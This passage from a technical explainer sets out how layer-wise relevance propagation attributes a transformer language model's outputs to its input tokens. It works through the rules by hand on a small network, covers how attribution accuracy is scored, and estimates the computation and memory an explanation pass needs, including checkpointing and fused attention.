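# The computational cost of layer-wise relevance propagation in large models, and what simplified rules gain and lose

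## What is a backward relevance pass, and how is its accuracy scored?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from that output's value, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and works backward layer by layer. At each layer it divides the value among the neurons that produced it, until every part of the input has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the pixels' shares form a heatmap.

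Researchers now apply LRP to language models, where it assigns shares of relevance to words, and the heatmap is often no longer the end product. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists newer uses for explanations of this general kind: correcting vision models that rely on spurious cues, finding the parts of a language model that retrieve facts from a prompt, and steering what a model writes. Errors in the shares do more damage in these uses than they do in a heatmap.

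LRP scores every input in a single backward pass, so it needs little computation compared with other methods in its field. On a large model the pass still takes time and memory, and users have simplified it in several ways. Judging a simplification requires an exact description of the pass and a way to score the result.

### From input to output

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of layers. Running the chain once from start to end is a forward pass. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and the number that a unit passes on is its activation. In the commonest kind of layer, unit j multiplies each incoming activation xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products together with a constant bⱼ (the bias), and applies a simple function g:

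zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ  and  xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

The sum is the linear part. A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0.

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. Standard software computes the gradients for all activations in a single backward pass. Training depends on this pass, and LRP can use the same software.

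A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. From these embeddings, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The target is the single value that an explanation accounts for. It is usually the logit of the predicted token, or the difference between two logits to explain, for example, why the model scored "are" higher than "is".

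Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each token has a running list of numbers that passes through the whole stack. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe this list, the residual stream, as a shared channel: every component reads from it and adds its own output back. The adding-back is the residual connection. A block has two main components:

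- Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token, compares queries with keys to get weights that sum to 1, and gives each token the weighted sum of the values.
- The feed-forward layer works on each token separately, with linear layers on either side of a non-linear function. In many newer models it also multiplies two results together, so that one acts as a gate on the other.

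Normalisation steps between these components divide a token's numbers by their overall size, which keeps them in a steady range.

### Sharing out relevance

Relevance is the share of the target that the method credits to one input, token or neuron. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the target and negative relevance as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a conservation constraint rather than by a specific formula. The relevances in every layer must add up to the target.

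f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = …

Here j runs over the units of one layer and i over the units of the layer beneath it. The formula by which one kind of layer hands relevance down is its propagation rule. For linear layers the basic one is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Unit j splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to each one's contribution to its sum, and each input adds up what it receives from all the units above. The small constant ε takes the sign of zⱼ (or plus, if zⱼ is 0), so it always moves the denominator away from zero. Without it, a unit whose positive and negative contributions almost cancel would pass very large relevances of opposite sign to its inputs.

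The function g has one input and one output, so its relevance doesn't have to be divided among inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) passes relevance through it unchanged. Some linear layers can use the γ-rule or its limit, the positive-only rule, instead of the ε-rule. Both favour contributions of one sign. Attention, gates and normalisation are harder to handle because they multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input. CP-LRP and AttnLRP extend LRP to them in different ways.

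A network small enough to work by hand shows the whole procedure. It has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂),  output = 3h₁ + h₂

For the input (2, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 4 and an output of 7. The backward pass, with ε = 0, starts from that 7. Since h₁ contributed 3 and h₂ contributed 4, those are their relevances. Because h₁ = 2 − 1, x₁ receives 2 times h₁'s relevance and x₂ receives −1 times it. Because h₂ = 2 + 2, each input receives half of h₂'s relevance.

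| | to x₁ | to x₂ | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from h₁ (relevance 3) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| from h₂ (relevance 4) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| input relevance | 8 | −1 | 7 |

The input x₁ receives more relevance than the whole output. The relevance of x₂ is negative because x₂ lowered the output by 3 through h₁ and raised it by only 2 through h₂.

A quicker way to get the same numbers is to multiply each input by the output's gradient with respect to it. The gradient is 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the products are again 8 and −1. This method, called gradient × input, matches the ε-rule on ReLU networks without biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this equivalence among the known reductions between methods.

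With biases, or with a sizeable ε, some relevance never reaches the inputs. For a unit with positive zⱼ, Bach and colleagues show that the inputs together receive

Rⱼ · ( 1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε) )

and the bias and ε absorb the rest. Putting ε = 1 into the small network makes the point in an exaggerated form. The input relevances become about 4.03 and 0.09, which sum to 4.11 instead of 7, and x₂ has changed sign. In practice ε is tiny next to zⱼ and absorbs next to nothing. Biases can absorb more. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the relevances of the input tokens equal the logit exactly only if all the model's biases are zero. Setting them to zero is therefore a handy test for bugs in an LRP program.

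### Why a correct total is not enough

Bach and colleagues warned at the outset that conservation neither singles out one explanation nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. In the small network, h₁ would then split its 3 into 2 and 1, and h₂ its 4 into 2 and 2. The inputs would get 4 and 3, which sum to 7 as required. The positive relevance of x₂ implies that it supports the output, but setting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 7 to 8. Crediting all 7 to x₂ would also satisfy conservation. If a method's rules guarantee the right sum, checking that sum does not test how the method divides relevance among the inputs.

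Here the ε-rule gets both the sign and the size of x₂'s contribution right. It does less well on x₁ if removal is the standard. The rule assigns x₁ a contribution of 8, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 5, from 7 to 2, because h₁ drops to zero and can go no lower. Whether 8 or 5 is correct depends on how contribution is defined. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this kind relies on such assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore can't use the total relevance or agreement among methods to decide which explanation to believe. They use external checks instead, and three of these provide most of the evidence on LRP in transformers.

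### Removing inputs in order of relevance

If an explanation has found the inputs that matter, then removing those inputs first should make the target fall quickly, and removing the least relevant ones first should hardly affect it. The faithfulness score measures the gap between these two curves. Achtibat and colleagues, who take it from work by Blücher and colleagues, compute the average height of each curve,

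A = (1/N) · Σₖ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾),  k = 0, …, N − 1

where f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the target after the removal of k of the N inputs. Then

faithfulness score = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

and higher is better. For the small network, with relevances 8 and −1, the most-relevant-first order removes x₁. The outputs are 7 and 2, with an average of 4.5. The opposite order removes x₂; the outputs are 7 and 8, and the average is 7.5. The score is 3. Ranking the inputs the wrong way round would give −3, and guessing gives 0 on average. In the experiments of Achtibat and colleagues on the language model Llama 2 7B, random relevances did score close to zero: −0.01 on film reviews and −0.07 on Wikipedia text.

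The flawed explanation from before, which credits 4 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, also scores 3 because it ranks the inputs in the same order. Wrong sizes and even wrong signs do not change the score as long as the order is right. The score is also in the units of the target, so a 2 on one dataset and a 10 on another do not mean that the method did five times better on the second.

Achtibat and colleagues "remove" a token from text by replacing its embedding with zeros. They add up the relevance over all the numbers in each token's embedding, rank the tokens by that sum, and remove them one at a time. They tested 4,000 samples, with passages of 512 tokens in the Wikipedia test.

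A known weakness of the score is that a passage full of zeroed tokens is unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in the logit may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than lost evidence. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that results can shift with the value that replaces a removed token. Taking the difference of two curves helps somewhat, because it cancels the damage that any removal would do, but it doesn't cancel damage that depends on which tokens are removed first.

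Papers from 2026 press the objection harder:

- *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls removal tests unreliable for large language models. Unnatural text can set off unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer, and a model that relies on knowledge stored in its weights may not react to the removal at all.
- *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a question of fairness. Methods differ in how they spread their scores, so a perturbation test can take away more information under one method than under another. The paper's own metrics correct for the expected loss.
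- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the out-of-training objection against explanation methods that themselves work by perturbing the input.

The score can still help compare two versions of LRP on the same model and data, since both are tested on the same odd inputs. A small difference in their scores is less reliable than a large one.

### Checking against a known answer

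For some tasks, people can say in advance which part of the input ought to matter. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, annotators have marked the words of a passage that contain the answer. Achtibat and colleagues take the questions that a model answers correctly, explain each answer, and score the explanations in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of questions for which the token with the highest relevance lies inside the marked answer. Overlap (intersection over union) is the number of tokens that are both marked and have positive relevance, divided by the number that are marked, have positive relevance, or both. If the answer has two tokens, and those two are among five with positive relevance, the overlap is 2/5.

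Arras and colleagues use subject-verb agreement instead. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. They collected about 29,000 samples from real text in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The target is the logit of the predicted form minus the logit of the other form, and the relevance should fall on the verb's subject.

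One accuracy measure is the mean reciprocal rank. For each sentence, it ranks the tokens by relevance and takes 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked subject token, then averages the results over all sentences. If the subject ranks first, second and fourth in three sentences, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Random relevances scored 0.36 on GPT-2 small and 0.33 on Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.15 on BERT, whose tokenizer yields longer inputs. A score of 0.4 is therefore only slightly better than chance on GPT-2 small but well above chance on BERT.

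Small scoring decisions can affect results more than real differences between methods do. An earlier benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. With correct labels, Arras and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 for a method that had scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small. They also tried a measure under which the subject should receive positive relevance and all other words should receive zero or negative relevance. Random relevances score 0.50 on this measure. CP-LRP and AttnLRP scored between 0.23 and 0.45, although the same explanations scored well above chance on mean reciprocal rank. The measure was flawed because context words can correctly receive positive relevance.

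Even with perfect labels, a marked answer only shows where a person would look, and the model may have used something else. Achtibat and colleagues concede that it is not entirely accurate to assume the model used the marked answer, but they consider the assumption good enough to show a trend. They say the test measures plausibility, and they use "faithfulness" only for removal tests.

In one of their own examples, the model Mixtral 8x7b reads a passage about the Normans and answers "France" when asked which country Normandy is in. AttnLRP puts the most relevance on "France" in the passage and CP-LRP puts it on "Normandy", so top-1 accuracy counts AttnLRP right and CP-LRP wrong. But a model of that size has very probably learned where Normandy is from its training data. If it answered from memory, "Normandy" was the word it needed, and CP-LRP was right. The grammar test is less likely to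 have this problem, because no stored fact reveals whether the subject of a particular sentence is plural. But a word such as "these" in front of the subject carries the same information, so the model could use that word instead of the subject.

### Replacing an activation and measuring the effect

Removal tests and marked answers score relevance at the input. LRP also assigns relevance to every activation inside the network, and activation patching tests those scores directly by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output.

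Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three forward passes. The first runs a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second runs a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depends on. The experiment needs a separate run for every component, which is why people want a way to estimate its results that takes less compute.

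Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, score such estimates. They work in the opposite direction, placing an activation from an altered prompt into the original run, and define the effect of component n as

c(n) = target with n replaced − target without the replacement

averaged over pairs of prompts. Their 100 pairs come from three sentence templates that differ only slightly in wording. In each, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object; the model must name the receiver, and the altered prompt swaps the two names. Accuracy is then the Pearson correlation between the estimated effects and the measured ones. It is 1 if the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

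For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while estimates that used LRP's coefficients in place of the gradients had a correlation of 0.956. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every estimate would leave the score unchanged.

The accuracy of the measured effects depends on the replacement value, and no known replacement is neutral. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that an activation of zero has no special meaning. The same is true of the zeroed embeddings in removal tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that zeros and random noise can both push a model far from its normal operation. It favors the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on a different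 prompt. These replacements keep the model closer to its usual state and delete only the information that varies between prompts.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption matters. To study where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they corrupted the prompt either with noise or by swapping in a similar subject. With noise, the effect of the feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapped subjects did. When GPT-2 small had to name the receiver, different attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) appeared important under the two kinds of corruption. Under noise, one head that earlier work had found to help with this task appeared to hurt it.

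They recommend swapping, but it has its own limitation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden will reveal components that distinguish the two but miss any that respond to political leaders in general. An explanation that gives such a component high relevance would score lower as a result.

The choice does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they set components to zero or replaced their activations with averages. Their results are also a reason for caution about the 0.956. Across six tasks and five models, they compared the LRP-based estimate with another fast estimate of the same replacement effects, which averages gradients over several points between the two prompts. The mean rank correlation between the two was 0.36. If each had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the true effects,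 their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. At least one must therefore fall well short of 0.9 on these tasks, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

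## How does the time of one pass grow with depth, width and context length?

The time a relevance pass takes is easier to predict than its accuracy, because almost all of the work is matrix multiplication and the model's dimensions determine the sizes of the matrices. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers.

### One linear layer

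In the forward pass, a linear layer performs one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights, so it needs about 2mn operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, uses the same count.

The ε-rule looks more expensive, because it adds up a fraction for every pair of input and output. But xᵢ is the same in every term of the sum for input i, so it can move outside:

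Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ]

Software can compute this in three steps:

1. Divide each output's relevance Rⱼ by zⱼ plus the ε term, and call the result sⱼ.
2. Multiply s by the transposed weight matrix to get cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ.
3. Multiply each cᵢ by xᵢ.

In the small network from the previous section, the hidden units had relevances of 3 and 4 and sums of 1 and 4, so step 1 gives 3 and 1. Step 2 gives 3·1 + 1·1 = 4 for x₁ and 3·(−1) + 1·2 = −1 for x₂. Step 3 multiplies these by the inputs, 2 and 1, to give 8 and −1, as before.

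Only step 2 uses the weights, and it takes 2mn operations per token, the same as the layer's forward step. The other steps process each input or output once. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, step 2 takes 33.6 million operations per token. Adding ε, dividing and multiplying take 12,288 operations in total, or 0.04% as many. Achtibat and colleagues also note that the ε-rule adds only element-wise operations to a basic backward pass.

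This way of computing LRP predates its use on large language models. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) splits the positive-only rule into four steps, the first of which recomputes the denominators with every negative weight replaced by 0. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) also uses four steps, for a general formula that covers both the ε-rule and the γ-rule. The ε-rule can skip the first step because the forward pass has already produced every zⱼ, but rules that alter the weights need a second matrix product to carry it out.

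LXT, the library that Achtibat and colleagues released with AttnLRP, implements the short version. Its forward step saves the layer's inputs, weights and outputs, and its backward step is then one division, one matrix product and one multiplication.

### Why a training step costs more

A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to estimate that training takes six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

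That rule is for training, which needs two gradients at every linear layer. The gradient with respect to the layer's inputs lets the layer below continue the backward pass, and the gradient with respect to the weights determines how training changes them. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each gradient takes as much compute as the forward product.

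A relevance pass doesn't update the weights, so it needs only the matrix product that propagates relevance toward the inputs, not the one that computes weight gradients. A forward pass and a relevance pass together take about four operations per weight per token, two thirds as many as a training step.

Not every implementation skips the weight gradients automatically. LXT's custom backward code returns nothing for the weights, so it never computes their gradients. The library's newer version obtains relevance from ordinary gradients, and there the user has to switch the weight gradients off. LXT's *Quickstart* recommends this to save memory, but it also saves time, because leaving them on would roughly double the operations the backward pass does in the linear layers.

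### From one layer to a transformer

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives the forward cost of one transformer block, component by component. Write T for the number of tokens, d for the width (the length of each token's list of numbers) and f for the factor by which the feed-forward layer widens that list:

| Component | Operations |
|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 6Td² |
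| Comparing queries with keys | 2T²d |
| Weighted sum of the values | 2T²d |
| Output of the attention layer | 2Td² |
| Feed-forward layer | 4fTd² |

With the common choice f = 4, a model of L blocks needs

forward pass ≈ 24LTd² + 4LT²d

The first term comes from the weight matrices. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that these matrices contain P ≈ 12Ld² weights, so this term is 2PT. The second term comes from the comparisons between tokens, which involve no weights.

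Gated feed-forward layers have three weight matrices instead of two, but designers usually make them narrower to compensate, so the formula still roughly holds. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral 8x7b, each token uses only a few of a block's feed-forward networks. P should count only the weights that a token uses, so a pass takes much less computation than if every weight were used.

For the relevance pass, the weight-matrix term stays the same, for the reasons above. The attention term doubles. Each of the two attention products combines two quantities that depend on the input, and AttnLRP sends relevance to both: to the attention weights and the values, then to the queries and the keys. That makes four products, the same four that *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) counts in an ordinary backward pass. Each costs as much as one forward product,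 so

relevance pass ≈ 24LTd² + 8LT²d

CP-LRP needs only one of the four, because it holds the attention weights constant. The two terms grow at different rates:

| Change | Weight-matrix term | Attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many layers | ×2 | ×2 |
| Twice the width | ×4 | ×2 |
| Twice as many tokens | ×2 | ×4 |

Models with about the same number of weights can therefore differ in computing time. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. The two models have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion weights by the formula above. But the attention term depends on L times d, so it is three times as large in the deeper model.

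Published formulas sometimes differ in their constants. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* counts a multiplication and the following addition as one operation, which halves every figure. The attention term of Kaplan and colleagues is half the size of the one above. This matches a model in which each token attends only to earlier tokens, which makes half of the comparisons unnecessary. *CWM* halves its attention operation count for the same reason. Plain software computes all the comparisons and then discards half of them, so the full count is safer for LRP.

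How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention begins to dominate the computation at about 8d tokens, or roughly 64,000 for a model of width 8,000. That estimate assumes gated feed-forward layers that are not narrowed. For the blocks described here, the point is 6d, both for a forward pass and for training, which triples the attention and weight-matrix terms alike. In a relevance pass with AttnLRP, the attention term doubles but the weight-matrix term does not, so the two are equal at 3d tokens. For a width of 4,096, attention therefore begins to dominate a relevance pass at about 12,000 tokens, compared with about 25,000 for running the model.

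### What "O(1)" means

Achtibat and colleagues list the computational complexity of LRP as O(1), measured in forward passes, meaning that an explanation takes a fixed number of passes regardless of the number of tokens, T. A method that removes tokens one at a time and reruns the model is O(T), meaning that the number of passes grows in proportion to T. It needs about 512 forward passes for 512 tokens.

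The front page of LXT's documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, describes the complexity as O(1) "with respect to the number of layers". This is true of the number of passes, but the time of each pass grows with depth. A model with 64 layers takes about twice as long to explain as one with 32 layers of the same width, because the relevance has to pass through twice as many layers.

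Arras and colleagues list one forward and one backward pass for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the same as for plain gradients. Checkpointing, which stores fewer activations and recomputes the rest, raises this to two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass also computes the relevance of every hidden activation, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) points out, so these scores require no further passes.

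The two formulas give the constant hidden in the O(1). On short inputs, where the weight matrices account for most of the compute, the relevance pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about 2 forward passes. On extremely long inputs, the relevance pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total approaches 3. Checkpointing adds one more forward pass in either case.

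Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, prove a bound that shows the absolute growth more clearly. Their program, DynamicLRP, applies a propagation rule to each elementary operation in a model. If the model's computation has n operations with m connections between them, the running time is

O( (C_fwd + C_bwd) · (n + m) )

where C_fwd and C_bwd are the costs of the most expensive single steps in the forward and backward directions. Adding layers raises n and m, while greater width or a longer input raises the two costs. The bound puts LRP in the same class as an ordinary backward pass, but both become slower as the model grows.

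### A model shaped like LLaMA 2-7B

For example, Llama 2 7B, the language model in the removal tests of Achtibat and colleagues, has 32 blocks of width 4,096, gated feed-forward layers of width 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each block has 67 million weights in attention (4 · 4,096²) and 135 million in the feed-forward layer (3 · 4,096 · 11,008), so the 32 blocks have 6.48 billion. The tables that convert tokens to embeddings and final activations to logits add 0.26 billion, for a total of 6.74 billion.

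The figures below were calculated here from the formulas, not measured. They use 2 · 6.74 billion operations per token for the weight matrices, which is about 2% too high because looking up an input embedding needs no multiplication.

| Trillions of operations | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: weight matrices | 6.9 | 55 |
| Forward pass: attention | 0.14 | 9 |
| Relevance pass: weight matrices | 6.9 | 55 |
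| Relevance pass: attention (AttnLRP) | 0.27 | 18 |
| One forward and one relevance pass | 14 | 137 |
| The same with checkpointing | 21 | 201 |

Attention accounts for 2% of the forward pass and 4% of the relevance pass at 512 tokens, and for 14% and 24% at 4,096 tokens, the longest input this model accepts. An input eight times as long therefore takes nearly ten times as much computation to explain. Relative to one forward pass on the same input, however, the total rises only from 2.0 to 2.1, and it is O(1) in this sense.

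A training step on the same text would take about 21 trillion operations at 512 tokens and 192 trillion at 4,096. So an explanation with checkpointing takes about as many operations as a training step without checkpointing.

On a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, the explanations without checkpointing would take 0.14 and 1.4 seconds, though real ones can take much longer.

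### Why equal operation counts can take unequal time

Operation counts predict time well when large matrix products dominate. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) states that the two should correlate for this reason when a language model reads a prompt. The same should hold for the matrix products in a relevance pass, which also handles all the tokens at once, but operation counts predict the time of its element-wise steps less well.

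A processor must load numbers from memory before it can compute with them. How To Scale Your Model uses example chips that can do roughly 240 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. If a step does fewer operations per byte, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an input of 512 tokens, and two bytes per number, the matrix product takes 17.2 billion operations and moves 42 million bytes. That is about 410 operations per byte, enough to keep the chip busy. The ε-rule's other steps take only 6.3 million operations, but LXT's code runs them as three separate steps (add ε, divide, multiply), each of which reads its numbers from memory and writes the results back. Together they move about 34 million bytes, and in that time the chip could have done 8 billion operations. By this estimate, the three steps take almost half as long as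 the matrix product, despite doing only 0.04% as much arithmetic.

The estimate assumes that matrix products run at the chip's full speed. Real ones are slower, so the element-wise share is smaller than estimated. The estimate still shows how the share changes with width. The product's work grows with the square of the width, while the element-wise traffic grows only in proportion to it, so the share is largest in narrow models and halves when the width doubles.

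The formulas are also inaccurate for very short inputs, because the processor has to load every weight once, however few tokens there are. With only 20 tokens, it does about 20 operations per byte loaded and spends most of its time loading weights. A pass therefore takes nearly the same time for any input below a few hundred tokens, and the time starts to grow linearly with T only above that length.

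Custom backward code can also lose the benefit of optimised routines, of which flash attention is the best known. Flash attention processes the keys and values in chunks and keeps running totals, so it never writes the full table of attention weights to memory. The number of operations still grows with T², but memory traffic, which the operation count leaves out, is far lower. Achtibat and colleagues did not use flash attention in their benchmarks because LRP needs access to the attention weights. Each block of the model above has 32 attention heads, so at 4,096 tokens the table has 32 · 4,096² = 537 million entries per block, which the processor has to write to memory and read back.

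Measured times differ much more than the number of passes would suggest. On a small image transformer of width 768, Lee and Millan Arias recorded about 60 explanations per second for gradient × input, 6 for AttnLRP and 10 for their own program. Part of that gap comes from the rules, because the LRP recipe for this model uses the γ-rule, which takes more computation. The implementation also matters. Arras and colleagues cut the time of AttnLRP on Llama 3.2 1B by more than a third by changing only how the software computes its rules.

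## How much memory does a pass need?

Explaining one output of a 7-billion-weight model at 4,096 tokens takes a second or two of computation by the estimate above, but the pass can run only on a processor with enough memory. A model that only has to produce an output needs little memory beyond its weights, because the software can overwrite each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, note that this reuse makes the memory for activations nearly independent of depth. A relevance pass can't overwrite the activations so soon.

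### What has to stay in memory

The ε-rule uses the inputs and sums of every linear layer. The forward pass computes these values, but the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, so it uses the first layer's values last. The program must either store each layer's values until the backward pass reaches that layer or recompute them.

The memory figures that follow are for a model shaped like Llama 2 7B, with 32 blocks of width 4,096 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. They are calculated from the model's dimensions, not taken from published measurements.

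At 4,096 tokens, one hidden state (the residual stream at one point in the model) takes 4,096 · 4,096 · 2 bytes, or 34 MB. Keeping one per block takes 1.07 GB. But each block also computes normalised copies, queries, keys, values and the outputs of its two components, and its gated feed-forward layer produces four lists of 11,008 numbers per token. Together these take about as much memory as 21 hidden states, which is 0.70 GB per block and 22 GB for the model.

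The attention weights take even more memory. Each of a block's 32 heads has a table of 4,096² entries, so the tables take 1.07 GB per block and 34 GB for the whole model. The model's own weights take 13.5 GB. A program that applies AttnLRP's rules directly may need twice as much memory for attention, because the rule for the softmax (the function that turns comparison scores into attention weights) uses both the softmax's inputs and its outputs.

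With H for the number of heads, and T, d and L as before, the pass keeps roughly

L · (21Td + HT²) numbers

Designers usually add heads as they widen a model, so the two terms and the weights grow as follows:

| Change | Weights | Hidden states and similar | Attention tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many layers | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Twice the width and twice the heads | ×4 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Twice as many tokens | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 |

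The weights use the most memory in a very wide model, and the activations use the most on a long input. At about 2,700 tokens, the attention tables in this example outgrow everything else the pass keeps.

Leaving the weight gradients switched on would add one number for every weight, which is another 13.5 GB here.

### Checkpointing

Checkpointing shrinks this store. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure for a chain of n layers:

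1. Divide the layers into k segments.
2. During the forward pass, keep the input of each segment and discard everything else.
3. Starting with the last segment, run it forward again from its stored input, and this time keep all its activations.
4. Run the backward pass through that segment, discard its activations, and repeat with the segment before it.

At any moment, memory holds k segment inputs and the activations of one segment. If every layer takes one unit, the total is

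n/k + k

which is smallest at k = √n, where it equals 2√n. For 32 layers, √32 is about 5.7. Six segments of five or six layers need 12 units instead of 32, and so do four segments of eight or eight segments of four.

This method requires one extra forward pass. Chen and colleagues measured about 30% more running time in training. In LRP, where the backward pass takes less computation, the operation counts above imply an increase closer to 50%. Chen and colleagues cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB. Reusing memory wherever possible had alone reduced memory use by a factor of two to three, but the total still grew in proportion to depth.

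Achtibat and colleagues give the memory of LRP with checkpointing as the square root of the number of layers in their table of costs, but as logarithmic in their text. The square root is right for the scheme they use, with two forward passes and one backward pass. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the description of the software package, also gives the square root. To reach a logarithm, Chen and colleagues apply the procedure again inside each segment, which gives

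g(n) = k + g(n/(k + 1)) = k · logₖ₊₁(n)

With k = 1, the memory needed is log₂ n units, or 5 for 32 layers. But recomputation grows from one forward pass to about five, on the order of n log n layer steps, so Chen and colleagues thought this setting might not be commonly used.

Even the square-root law is a poor guide to a transformer of this size. It assumes that a segment's input takes as much memory as the inside of a layer. In the example, the input of a block is one hidden state of 34 MB, while the block's inside, with one set of attention tables, takes 1.77 GB, or 53 times as much. If b is the size of an input and a the size of a block's inside, the total is

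kb + (n/k)a

and the best k is √(na/b). That comes to 41, more than the 32 blocks available, so the best choice is to make every block its own segment. The pass then keeps 2.8 GB of activations, compared with 10.8 GB for six segments. Memory grows linearly with depth again, but by only 34 MB per block.

Because layers differ in size, Chen and colleagues proposed searching over memory budgets instead of using a fixed k. *Optimal checkpointing for heterogeneous chains* (2019) describes a tool that measures each layer's memory and time, then searches for the least recomputation that fits a given memory limit.

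Checkpointing doesn't make the relevance less accurate as long as the second forward pass reproduces the first. Dropout would make the two passes differ, because it sets random activations to zero during training. The Hugging Face library, which supplies the models, allows checkpointing only in training mode, so LXT switches the model to that mode and sets the dropout rate to zero.

### Attention without the table

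With a checkpoint at every block, the program must still hold one block's attention tables in memory at a time, which would take 69 GB at 32,768 tokens. Fused attention, such as flash attention, avoids storing these tables by computing attention in one step on the graphics processor (GPU). Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several other versions.

Suppose a token attends to three tokens with values 16, 8 and 4, and the exponentials of its comparison scores are 1, 3 and 4. The plain method computes the weights 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8 and then the weighted sum, which is 7. The fused method keeps two running totals, one of the exponentials and one of the exponentials times the values. These totals are 1 and 16 after the first token, 4 and 40 after the second, and 8 and 56 after the third. Dividing 56 by 8 also gives 7, and the program never has to hold all the weights at once.

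For the backward pass, the fused program stores one number per token and head and recomputes pieces of the table from the queries and keys. This is a small-scale form of checkpointing. In the example at 4,096 tokens, comparing the queries with the keys again takes only 4.4 trillion operations, about 7% of a forward pass, and saves 34 GB.

Achtibat and colleagues did without this saving in 2024, but the current version of LXT can use both flash attention and PyTorch's built-in attention function. It obtains relevance by multiplying activations by an altered gradient, and the alterations all happen outside the fused step:

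- On the way back, LXT halves the gradient at the attention output, before it enters the fused step. This applies the half rule to the product of attention weights and values.
- It halves the gradients of the queries and keys after they leave the fused step. This applies the half rule to the product of queries and keys.

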